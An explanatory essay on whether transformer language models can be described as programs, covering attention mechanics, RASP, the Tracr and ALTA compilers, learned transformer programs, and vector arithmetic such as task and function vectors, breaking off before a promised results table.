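# Whether transformer language models can be described as programs, and what such descriptions explain

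## How a transformer computes, and what calling it a program could mean

A transformer is a type of neural network, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. A language model takes in text and gives each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Trained transformers of the same size differ in their parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. No person chose these numbers, and someone who read through them would learn very little.

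Some researchers think a transformer's weights encode something like a program, a procedure whose steps a person could name and follow. This claim is hard to make precise because a transformer is also a program in another sense, which nobody disputes but which explains almost nothing. Distinguishing the two senses requires some knowledge of how the network processes a sentence.

### One sentence through the network

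*GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* (Mody, 2023) uses Python to rebuild the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has about 124 million parameters. Given the sentence "Not all heroes wear capes.", the model's tokenizer cuts the text into seven tokens ("capes" becomes "cap" and "es", and the full stop counts as one) and replaces each with its number in a vocabulary of 50,257: 3673, 477, 10281, 5806, 1451, 274, 13. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so the network first looks each one up in a table that holds a learned vector of 768 numbers, called an embedding, for every token. A second table holds a learned vector for each position in the text, and the network adds the two vectors for each token. Without the position vectors, the network would lose most information about word order.

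Suppose the model has only the first four tokens and must predict the fifth. It holds four vectors, one per position, and GPT-2's 12 layers only add to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. No layer overwrites the stream, but a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added by adding its negative. In *Transformers for software engineers*, Nelson Elhage, the first author of that paper, describes the stream as a data structure with two operations, a query that takes its dot product with some vector to get a single number and an update that adds a vector to it.

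Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at all the positions it may read from, and takes a weighted average of their values:

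$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ is the query, key or value for one position, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key (64 in this GPT-2). Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In an invented head with $d_k = 4$, suppose the query at "wear" is (2, 2, 0, 0).

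| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (10, 0) |
| all | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | (10, 0) |
| heroes | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 6 | 3 | 0.81 | (0, 10) |
| wear | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 0) |

The weighted average is (0.8, 8.1), which is mostly the value from "heroes". Another learned matrix expands this average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the residual stream at "wear". One might describe this head as fetching the subject of a verb.

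Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to help training. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would push softmax into a region where learning nearly stalls. A mask also gives every later position a weight of zero. The whole sentence is present during training, so without the mask a head at "wear" could read the later word "cap", which would make the prediction task pointless.

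GPT-2 has 12 heads in each layer. "Attention Is All You Need" describes joining the heads' outputs end to end and multiplying the result by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so the heads in a layer work independently. Each head also has two separable parts. Its query and key matrices determine which positions it copies from, and its value and output matrices determine what it copies. Written in this equivalent form, the network looks much more like a list of operations.

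The MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\,xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

GPT-2 uses a smoothed version of the maximum. Each of its MLP layers has 3,072 neurons. Each neuron computes one dot product with the stream, passes it through the smoothed maximum, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the result. These steps are simple, but an MLP is hard to understand because all 3,072 neurons perform them at once.

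Before each of these parts, the network applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so that (2, 2, 3) becomes roughly (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41). It then applies a learned scale and offset. Layer normalisation keeps training stable. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, except for a scaling factor. That factor varies with the input, so a description that omits it is an approximation.

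After the last layer, the network takes the dot product of the final vector at "wear" with a learned vector for each of the 50,257 tokens, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In Mody's made-up example, which has a vocabulary of seven words, "capes" gets 0.85, "the" gets 0.10 and the full stop gets 0.05. To generate longer text, one picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

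### Training and generalisation

Training starts from random weights. The training code runs the network on a piece of text and checks, at every position, what probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Because the text already contains the correct next tokens, nobody has to label it. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over positions: a probability of 0.85 for the right token contributes 0.16, and a probability of 0.05 contributes 3.0. The training code then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent applies the update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \mathrm{loss}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ for a small step size. GPT-3's training covered 300 billion tokens. Because the loss depends only on the output probabilities, two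 sets of weights that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if their internal computations differ.

Generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. Handling new inputs of the same kind as the training data is different from handling inputs of a new kind. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, state the usual assumption that training texts are independent draws from a single probability distribution. New inputs of the same kind are further draws from that distribution. Suppose a network trains on sums of three-digit numbers, with some pairs held back. The assumption gives some reason to expect correct answers on the held-back pairs, but not on five-digit sums, because the distribution never produces them.

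Among inputs that differ in kind from the training data, those longer than any in training matter most for describing a transformer as a program. GPT-2's table of position vectors stops at 1,024, so the network has no defined output for a longer text. Vaswani and colleagues instead used fixed sine and cosine waves, which supply a vector for any position, partly because they hoped the model would extrapolate to longer sequences. Their model therefore has a defined output for longer texts, but that output may be wrong.

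### The trivial sense and the substantive sense

A transformer's computation is arithmetic that a computer carries out by running written code, so in one sense the network is a program, and a short one. Phuong and Hutter describe a complete GPT, including training and text generation, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. Mody's 60-line Python program, loaded with GPT-2's published weights, continues "Alan Turing theorized that computers would one day become" with "the most powerful machines on the planet." In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published MicroGPT, a single file of about 200 lines that trains and runs a GPT without any machine-learning library, as Julio explains in *Demystifying AI*.

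This code contains nothing about heroes or capes, and with random weights the same 60 lines produce gibberish. *Transformers for software engineers* describes the layers as the instructions of a very unusual machine and the weights as their operands. We can know a machine's instruction set and still know little about what a particular piece of software does.

The substantive claim is that the weights, too, can be described as a procedure, one much shorter than the weights themselves, with steps that mean something in terms of the task ("find the subject of this verb", "carry the one"). Such a program description is a sequence of named steps that one could run without the weights. Elhage and colleagues compare the search for one to reverse engineering a compiled binary into readable source code. The comparison describes the work well but may make success seem more likely than it is. An engineer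 working on a binary knows there is source code to recover because somebody normally wrote it, but GPT-2's weights came from gradient descent on text, which gives no such assurance.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) present the idea that networks learn parameters which implement algorithms as only "one way of thinking about" what happens inside them. They divide the reverse engineering of a network into splitting it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Splitting is already difficult because, they say, single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. If the weights contain a program, its variables therefore need not correspond to individual neurons or heads.

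### Functions, tables, circuits and programs

We also need to distinguish "program" from some related ideas. A small example that helps is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.

The function pairs each string with its right answer but doesn't specify how to get from one to the other. A lookup table lists the pairs. It needs 1,024 rows for strings of ten digits and over a million for strings of twenty, and it gives no answer for a string without a row. A circuit diagram is more compact. Nine gates, each of which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, are enough for every ten-digit string. But the diagram has ten input wires, so an eleven-digit string needs a new diagram. A program covers all lengths with one text. It starts with "even", goes through the string, and flips the answer at every 1.

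Another program for the same function counts the 1s and then checks whether the count is even. The two programs give the same output for every string, so comparing outputs can't show which one a machine is running. They differ only in their intermediate values. After reading 1101, the counting program stores 3, while the flipping program stores only "odd".

The boundaries are less sharp than this suggests. One can write any finite table as a program with one "if" per row. The table then differs from the flipping program in length, because it grows with the number of inputs it covers and the flipping program does not. So the claim that weights encode a program is partly a claim about compression.

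Transformers do not fit neatly into these notions. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so, like a program, it can process four tokens or four hundred. But its number of layers is fixed. For any given input length, a single pass follows a fixed diagram of operations, with no loop that can repeat as many times as needed for a particular input.

Transformers can also hold tables. Elhage and colleagues consider one with no layers, where the embedding goes straight to the output scores. The best such a network can do is approximate a table of which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). With GPT-2's vocabulary, that table has about 2.5 billion entries. GPT-2 can't store a row for every longer context, because there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of four tokens and it has only 124 million weights. Even so, it need not have learned a program. Its weights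 might hold many thousands of partial tables and rules of thumb whose contributions add up in the residual stream, with no description of the whole that is much shorter than the weights.

### Three questions

The claim that a transformer "works out whether the number of 1s is odd by counting them" could mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

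Whether a transformer could run a particular program is a question about the architecture. Researchers can answer it by writing suitable weights by hand or by proving that none exist. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects recipes for writing such weights, from basic arithmetic in MLPs to routing data by attention. RASP, a family of small programming languages whose instructions correspond to transformer components, serves a similar purpose. None of this involves training, so weights that count perfectly might exist, but gradient descent might never come near them.

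Another question is whether the weights of a particular trained network run a given program. Matching outputs cannot settle this, as the counting and flipping programs show. An investigator has to find internal states that correspond to the program's variables, then alter them and check whether the output changes as it would in the program.

Sharkey and colleagues define mechanistic interpretability as work on the mechanisms underlying generalisation, so for them, explaining generalisation is close to the main purpose of finding the program that the weights run. But a network can run a program faithfully and still be wrong on longer strings, if the program is wrong there. Even a correct program does not explain why training arrived at it rather than at a table of the training examples, which would have fitted the data equally well. One proposed answer is the program synthesis hypothesis,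 which holds that deep learning works because training in effect searches for simple, compositional programs that fit the data.

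## Programming languages built from transformer operations

Writing a transformer's weights by hand is tedious even for a small task, and the RASP languages make it easier. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the original RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), and the other systems in this section derive from it.

A RASP program starts from two sequences: `tokens`, which is the input, and `indices`, which numbers the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Everything it computes is either a sequence of the same length or a square table of true/false values with a row and a column for every position. A transformer likewise keeps one vector per position, and each of its attention heads computes one weight for every pair of positions.

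### The instructions

Elementwise operations, which correspond to the MLP, work on each position separately. For example, on the input "hey", `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3. RASP allows any function here, on the grounds that a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function, but this ignores how large the MLP would have to be.

`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equals" or "is less than", and returns a table of true and false values. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is true if the key at position *j* and the query at position *i* satisfy the comparison. This corresponds to the part of an attention head that determines which positions to copy from. A head can imitate such a table by giving every selected pair the same high score and every other pair a strongly negative one, so that softmax divides the weight equally among the selected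 positions.

`aggregate` takes one of these tables and a sequence, and for each row of the table it averages the sequence's values at the selected positions. Suppose the first row selects position 0, the second selects positions 0 and 1, and the third selects all three. Aggregating 10, 20, 30 then gives 10, 15, 20. `aggregate` corresponds to the attention head's weighted average of values, and it is the only RASP instruction that moves information between positions.

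Attention averages values, so it can't count directly. RASP programs instead calculate a sequence's length from an average. They put a 1 at the first position and a 0 everywhere else, and have every position select the whole sequence. On "abc", the average of 1, 0 and 0 is 1/3, and an elementwise operation can invert this to get 3, the length. A similar method gives `selector_width`, which counts how many positions each row of a table selects.

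Reversing a string now takes two lines:

`flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)`

`reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)`

On "abc" the indices are 0, 1, 2 and the opposite indices are 2, 1, 0. Each position therefore looks for the letter at the other end:

| Position | Index it looks for | a (index 0) | b (index 1) | c (index 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | F | F | **T** | c |
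| 1 | 1 | F | **T** | F | b |
| 2 | 0 | **T** | F | F | a |

The program needs a transformer with two layers and one head in each. The first head computes 1/3, the first MLP converts this to 3 and then to the opposite indices, and the second head fetches the letters. The two lines don't depend on a particular length, so they reverse a string of any length.

A program can sort tokens with two attention heads. The first counts, for each token, how many others are smaller. That count gives the token's place in the sorted order, and the second head moves it there. For 3, 1, 2 the counts are 2, 0, 1, so the 3 goes to the last place and the 1 to the first.

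Like the transformer, RASP has no open-ended loops, and whether one position selects another may depend only on the values at those two positions.

### What ordinary training found on the same tasks

A RASP program implies a number of layers and heads that should be enough for its task. Weiss and colleagues checked this by training ordinary transformers of the implied sizes on eight tasks, with sequences of up to 100 tokens. The best network for each task got over 99.5% of test outputs right, except on the task of listing the distinct tokens in order of frequency, where it got 96%.

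They then compared the trained heads' attention patterns with the tables in their own programs by eye. The patterns fully matched on only one task, counting how often each token occurs in an input that begins with a special marker. They partly matched on reversal, where the second head did what `flip` does, but the first mostly favoured the last position instead of spreading its attention evenly over the sequence. The sequence length can also be worked out from the last position's index, so the first head may be finding the length in a different way. The patterns did not match on the other six tasks.

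A trained network can sort very differently from the hand-written program. When Weiss and colleagues removed one of the two layers, accuracy on reversal fell to 23%, but accuracy on sorting stayed at 99%. The one-layer network had fairly uniform attention, and they think it was counting how often each possible token occurred and using the counts to produce the sorted list. This method, known as bucket sort, is valid but works only because the inputs used an alphabet of 100 tokens, a limit the hand-written program doesn't have.

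A further experiment added a second term to the loss, which penalised attention patterns that differed from the program's. Networks trained this way on three of the harder tasks reached 99% accuracy or more, and their attention patterns resembled the program's. One of these tasks was to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. Networks trained only on the answers to this task had also reached 99.6%, but with different attention patterns. Gradient descent can therefore reach weights close to the program's, but training on the answers alone did not produce them.

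### From a program to weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out the layers and heads that a program needs but did not produce the weights themselves. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that does. Given a RASP program, Tracr

1. draws a graph of which variables depend on which;
2. lists every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length;
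3. translates each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-and-aggregate pair into an attention head;
4. assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on;
5. gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, which nothing else may use;
6. writes out the weight matrices.

One example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx", the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold information about the input, such as which token is at the position. An MLP writes 1 to the thirteenth if the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head averages these values over the positions so far and writes the result to the fourteenth.

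We know which program a compiled network runs because the compiler put it there. Lindner and colleagues built Tracr mainly for testing new tools that read programs out of networks, since a tool's output on a compiled network can be compared with the known program. They describe this test as a minimum bar, because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr's networks also leave out layer normalisation, and their tables cover inputs only up to a length the user sets, even when the program as written would work for any length.

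To make the networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only one matrix, which maps between the full stream and the compressed one. The loss penalised wrong outputs and any difference from the original network's layer outputs. They reduced the "x"-counting network's residual stream from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy.

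A compressed sorting network also stayed nearly perfect, but its internal computations no longer matched the original's. The average cosine similarity between the two networks' layer outputs, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, was around 0.8. The original had a separate dimension for each place and stored a token's target place by switching on the matching dimension. The compressed network seems to have stored it as a single number that grows with the place. Both networks compute a target place and then move the token there, so one could reasonably say they run the same program with different encodings. But a researcher who searched the compressed network for the variable in its original form would not find it, even though gradient descent started from the program and the loss rewarded staying close to it.

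### Programs that a transformer can express but does not learn

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) describes another language and compiler that lift two of these restrictions. ALTA supports loops. Its compiler gives every layer the same weights, so the network applies one layer repeatedly, and the program can set a stopping condition. ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with short lists of rules. For example, checking whether a string of *N* letters from an alphabet of *K* belongs to a vocabulary of *V* words can be done with *V* rules instead of a full table of *K*ᴺ entries.

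The ALTA paper's main example is the earlier task of checking for an odd number of 1s, for which it gives both the flipping program and the counting program. In the flipping program, each position stores a parity, which starts as its own digit, and a flag for whether that parity is final. At first only the leftmost position is final. In each layer, a position whose left neighbour is final combines the neighbour's parity with its own and becomes final too. On 1, 0, 1 the stored parities go from 1, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The last entry, 0, means that the number of 1s is even. A string of *N* digits takes *N* − 1 layers. The program has seven rules, one of which is roughly "if I am not final, my left neighbour is final with parity 1, and my parity is 0, then set my parity to 1".

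The counting program needs only one layer. An attention head counts the 1s, and the MLP looks up whether the count is even. The MLP needs a separate rule for each possible count.

Shaw and colleagues compared what happens when these programs are compiled and when a network has to learn them from strings of at most 20 digits. They tested two versions of the flipping program, one in which a position finds its neighbour by relative position ("one to the left") and one in which it uses the neighbour's index. For each program they also trained the MLP on a record of the program's variables at every step and compiled the remaining weights. Finally, they trained eight ordinary versions of the network on the right answers alone. The detailed results in *ALTA* give these accuracies, in per cent:

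| How the network got its weights | Up to 20 digits | Over 20 digits | Over 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled from any of the programs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MLP trained on steps of flipping, relative position | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MLP trained on steps of flipping, index | 100 | 52 | 51 |
| MLP trained on steps of counting | 100 | 78 | 50 |
| Trained on answers only (eight versions) | 100 | 49–65 | 48–52 |

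One of the eight ordinary versions had 40 layers with shared weights and used relative positions, so it was large enough to run the flipping program on every test string. It got 54% of the longer strings right and 48% of those with more than 20 ones, where guessing would score about 50%. Ordinary networks did better than guessing on longer strings only because some of those strings had no more ones than the training strings. Once strings had slightly more than 20 ones, each network gave the same answer for all of them, which is correct for every other number of ones.

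The middle rows can be explained by whether the program needs all its rules on the training data. Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal on a set of training data if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change what it does on that data. They proved that a minimal program's compiled MLP weights are a local optimum of a loss that penalises both wrong steps and large weights, meaning that changing any single weight increases the loss. This doesn't hold for a program that isn't minimal, because weights with no effect on the training data only add to the penalty. The counting program never uses its rule for 23 ones on strings of 20 digits, so the rule can't be learned from them. The flipping program with relative positions uses all seven of its rules on short strings, and it was the one that generalised.

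Training doesn't have to settle at a given local optimum. The ordinary networks could have settled on the seven rules, but their errors looked more like those of the counting program, which needs 31 rules to cover the training strings. Shaw and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, transformers have no preference for programs with fewer rules. The behaviour better fits the program that needs the fewest layers. This evidence concerns only the networks' outputs, so it doesn't establish that they count. The comparison also measures simplicity by the number of rules in ALTA, and another language might rank the two programs differently.

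The same gap appears on larger tasks. ALTA's program for adding two numbers has 884 rules, and the compiled network got every test sum right with numbers of up to 50 digits. Training sums of at most three digits use every rule needed for longer numbers. In the SCAN benchmark, a network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, including combinations that were not in training. Shaw and colleagues compiled a program that gets every example right, even without the rules that the training examples never use. Ordinary networks with up to 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers generalised poorly on the same tests, and adding layers did not help.

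### Networks built to be read as code

One response to this gap is to constrain the network so that whatever it learns is a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) impose Tracr's layout from the start of training. Each variable has its own slot in the residual stream. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, pairs each query value with exactly one key value, and copies from a single position. Each MLP reads only two variables, so it is small enough to write out as a table.

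Gradient descent can't adjust all-or-nothing choices like these directly, so during training the network uses probabilities over the possible options. A "temperature" setting gradually moves the choices closer to all-or-nothing. After training, Friedman and colleagues keep the most probable option for each choice and convert the resulting network into a Python program that computes exactly the same function.

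In the first test, a network was given strings like "a1b2b2a" and had to output the number that followed the last letter's earlier appearance, here 1. It learned to do this perfectly with two attention heads. The first head copies the previous token to each position, so the "1" is labelled "a". At the final "a", the second head finds the number with that label and copies it.

They then trained networks on seven of the RASP tasks, using inputs of at most 8 tokens (16 for the two bracket tasks). The line counts are for the Python programs before and after automatic pruning.

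| Task | Accuracy (%) | Lines | Lines after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the input | 99.79 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each token's occurrences | 100 | 324 | 160 |
| Count distinct tokens that occur equally often | 98.40 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 1,503 | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets, one type | 99.30 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets, two types | 99.09 | 5,406 | 733 |

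A RASP program can reverse a string of any length in two lines, while the learned program takes 713 lines to reverse strings of up to 8 tokens, and it is almost always correct. Some of the extra length is formatting and library code, but much of it reflects what the network learned. Friedman and colleagues read a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines, which was also over 99% accurate. One of its heads checks for a 1 in the input when filling the early places of the output, and for a 4 when filling later ones. If it finds a 1, it makes the program more likely to output 1 in the early places. This is a heuristic, a rule that helps on a limited range of inputs but doesn't sort anything by itself. The program is accurate because it combines many such rules.

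When Friedman and colleagues doubled both input length and vocabulary size to 16, their networks became less accurate on most tasks and, in the worst case, trailed ordinary transformers by more than 50 percentage points. The restricted design does not explain every failure. A short, fully general program for reversal fits the design, yet two-layer networks trained from random weights got only about 24% of tokens right. When the experimenters set the attention heads by hand to follow that program and fixed which variables the MLP read, training filled in the rest and reached 99.9% in two runs out of three. Accuracy was still about 95% when only the MLP started from random weights. It fell to between 18% and 40% when the second head's pairing of queries and keys started at random, which shows that the difficulty lay in finding the right attention pattern.

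The method also works on some real text. On a standard test of labelling names in news articles as people, places or organisations, the learned program scored 76.1 on F1, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms. An ordinary transformer scored 70.5, and giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. Readers can see how the program tells places from organisations. For example, one head copies the category of the previous word, and a word like "at" or "In" counts in favour of a place. Friedman and colleagues say that such a program is better understood as a collection of readable features than as one readable algorithm. Although each line is clear, there may be no shorter way to describe the whole program.

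Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim for shorter programs in *Weights to Code*. In their Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of ordinary numbers. A head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually takes two numbers and returns one. After training, they test whether each head follows a simple rule, such as "copy from the previous position" or "copy the largest of the last few values", and search for a short formula that fits each MLP's inputs and outputs. Because the formulas are fitted, they can differ slightly from the network, unlike Friedman and colleagues' Python.

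One network learned to output 1 when exactly one of the last two binary digits is 1. Call the current digit $x_t$ and the previous one $x_{t-1}$. The raw code looks unpromising: it multiplies $(x_{t-1} - 0.41)$ by $(x_t - 0.41)$ and by 3.57, subtracts 0.61, multiplies by −0.56, and then adds small multiples of the two digits. Multiplied out and rounded, it comes to

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

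which is 0 for two 0s, 1 for a 0 and a 1 in either order, and 0 for two 1s.

The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00, rounded to two decimal places, on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Accuracy was lower on the other four: binary addition (0.99), checking brackets (0.98), dividing a binary number by three (0.67) and simulating motion in a magnetic field (0.02). On five other tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object, the errors were small.

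All inputs had length 10, and some of the programs depend on that length. To compute running totals, the network reads the ten numbers followed by the totals it has produced so far. The extracted program adds the latest total to the number nine places back, which is the next one to include. With eleven numbers, the next one would be ten places back, so the program would add the wrong number. Here the extracted code accurately describes what the network learned, and reading it shows that the learned method works only for inputs of length 10.

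Zhang and colleagues also found that programs extracted for the same task can differ greatly in length and form, depending on the network's design. The program for adding the last two numbers was 22 lines long when it came from a network with one layer and one head. It was 123 lines long when it came from a network with four layers and eight heads per layer, because many heads did the same job. A penalty on the output weights made programs from larger networks much shorter. When they removed the MLPs from a network that picks the larger of two numbers, the network used a head that copies the larger number instead of calculating the answer with a formula.

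### From possible weights to trained ones

These systems show that transformer weights can run programs. We know which program a network runs if it was compiled by Tracr or ALTA, or converted exactly into Python. But in each case someone wrote the program first or restricted the network so that it could hold little other than such a program. GPT-2 was trained without a prewritten program or these restrictions. Its heads can spread their attention over many positions, its variables can share dimensions, and Friedman and colleagues note that there is no clear way to convert an arbitrary transformer into a RASP program. To find out whether ordinary training produces weights that run a program of this kind, researchers have to examine networks that nobody designed to be readable.

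## Computation as operations on vectors

RASP describes a transformer in terms of symbols, but the network operates only on vectors. Some researchers therefore treat vector operations, such as addition, projection onto a line and rotation, as the individual steps of the program. Adding a vector is worth naming as a step if the same vector has the same effect for many different inputs.

### One vector for many capitals

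Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the vocabulary only four words. Poland is (−1, 2), Warsaw is (1, 2), China is (−1, −2) and Beijing is (1, −2). The first number separates countries from capitals, and the second separates the Polish pair from the Chinese pair. As in GPT-2, the network scores each word by the dot product of its vector with the stream.

| Stream | Poland | Warsaw | China | Beijing |
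|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | **5** | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| (−1, 2) + (2, 0) = (1, 2) | 3 | **5** | −5 | −3 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | −5 | **5** | 3 |
| (−1, −2) + (2, 0) = (1, −2) | −5 | −3 | 3 | **5** |

Adding (2, 0) turns Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing, although the vector contains nothing about either country. Softmax gives "Poland" a probability of 0.88 before the addition and "Warsaw" 0.88 after it. Projecting the stream onto the second axis instead keeps the country and discards whether the word is a capital.

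Vectors like this first attracted attention in word2vec, a small model from 2013 that gives every word one fixed vector. Training raises the dot product between the vectors of words that often occur together. As the AI researcher François Chollet recounts in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Mikolov and colleagues at Google found that they could take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman" and get a vector close to "queen". Nobody had trained the model to do this. Other vectors turned singular nouns into plurals, or wild animals into the closest pet.

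Adding a single fixed vector represents some relations poorly. If adding a vector turned "hot" into "cold" and also "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would change nothing, so the vector would have to be zero. Adding the same vector to two different points also leaves the distance between them unchanged, which makes it hard to send both Spain and Argentina to "Spanish". This is still possible, because each resulting point only has to score highest for the right word, but word2vec-style arithmetic does badly on such relations in practice.

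### Addition inside a language model

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for this kind of addition in six transformers, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. They used in-context learning, in which a model continues a pattern of worked examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The three main tasks were naming a country's capital, capitalising the first letter of a colour word and putting verbs into the past tense.

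The researchers tracked what happened between layers by scoring the residual stream partway through the network against the vocabulary, as if it had come from the last layer. In one run, they gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, a prompt that stated Somalia's capital and asked for Poland's. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. The model seemed to retrieve the argument, Poland, and then apply a function that returns a country's capital. The change typically came from the MLP's addition to the stream.

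An MLP can compute a different output for each input, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the same output works for other countries. To test this, Merullo and colleagues saved the output vector from a single example and put it into unrelated text. They ran GPT-2 Medium on nonsense such as "table mug free China", repeated so that "China" was the natural next word, and replaced the outputs of roughly the last six MLPs with the saved vector. "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all countries, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third, and it ranked first 21.3% of the time. The equivalent vector for capitalising succeeded 53.5% of the time, and the one for the past tense 7.8%.

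The vector reliably pushes in the right direction, but often not far enough. It had no real effect for about 37% of countries, perhaps because the model only weakly associates rarely mentioned countries with their capitals. Sometimes it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

Capitalisation gives the best evidence that a constant vector can stand in for part of the network. GPT-2 Medium answered 41% of the colour questions correctly. Removing the top third of its MLPs reduced accuracy to 4.5%, and adding the capitalising vector in their place raised it to 29.5%. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it made the first letter lower-case.

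The mechanism appears when the model has to recall an answer from training, but not when the answer is already in the prompt and attention can copy it. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 of BLOOM's MLPs, which total 39 billion parameters. On the colour task, accuracy fell by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to capitalise the word, but by only 17% when it could copy the word unchanged.

They also found no sign of the two-stage pattern on three relations that aren't one-to-one, including a country's official language and a famous person's nationality. Yet GPT-2 Medium answered over 70% of the questions on those two correctly, more than on any of the three extra one-to-one tasks they tried. It must recall these facts in some other way, so vector addition can't be the general method for factual recall even in this small model. In the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, capitalising words worked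 well, but the effects on capital cities and verbs were weaker.

### Vectors that select a task

In these experiments, adding the vector performs the last step of the task. Other vectors seem to specify which task the network should perform, and the later layers then perform it.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which should continue with "Yellow". They suspected that the early layers compress the examples into one vector at the last arrow, and that the later layers apply this vector to "Corn". This is hard to check in an ordinary run because every layer can read both the examples and "Corn".

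They separated the two stages with a dummy query. They ran the model on the examples followed by "Plum →" and saved the vector at the last arrow, partway through the network. Then they ran it on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with the saved vector. The saved vector can't contain anything about corn, and it is the second run's only source of information about the examples. Over 18 tasks and seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this kept 80–90% of the accuracy of normal in-context learning. Without the saved vector, the models reached only 10–20%.

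The vector also usually overrides examples that contradict it. Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of verbs being changed to the past tense and inserted the vector for the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. On two other pairs of conflicting tasks, it followed the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time. All the tasks had one-token answers, and the experiments do not explain how the network builds or uses the vector.

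Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced similar vectors to particular attention heads. For each task, they averaged every head's output over many prompts with correct examples. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer show what the task is, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. The increase in the probability of the right answer measures how much task information that head carries. In GPT-J, they kept the ten highest-scoring heads out of 448 and added up their average outputs:

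$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of ten heads (the same for every task), $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is a head's average output on task $t$, and $v_t$ is the function vector. To use the vector, one adds it to the residual stream at the last token, in a layer about a third of the way through the network.

The accuracies below are averages over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation. They cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

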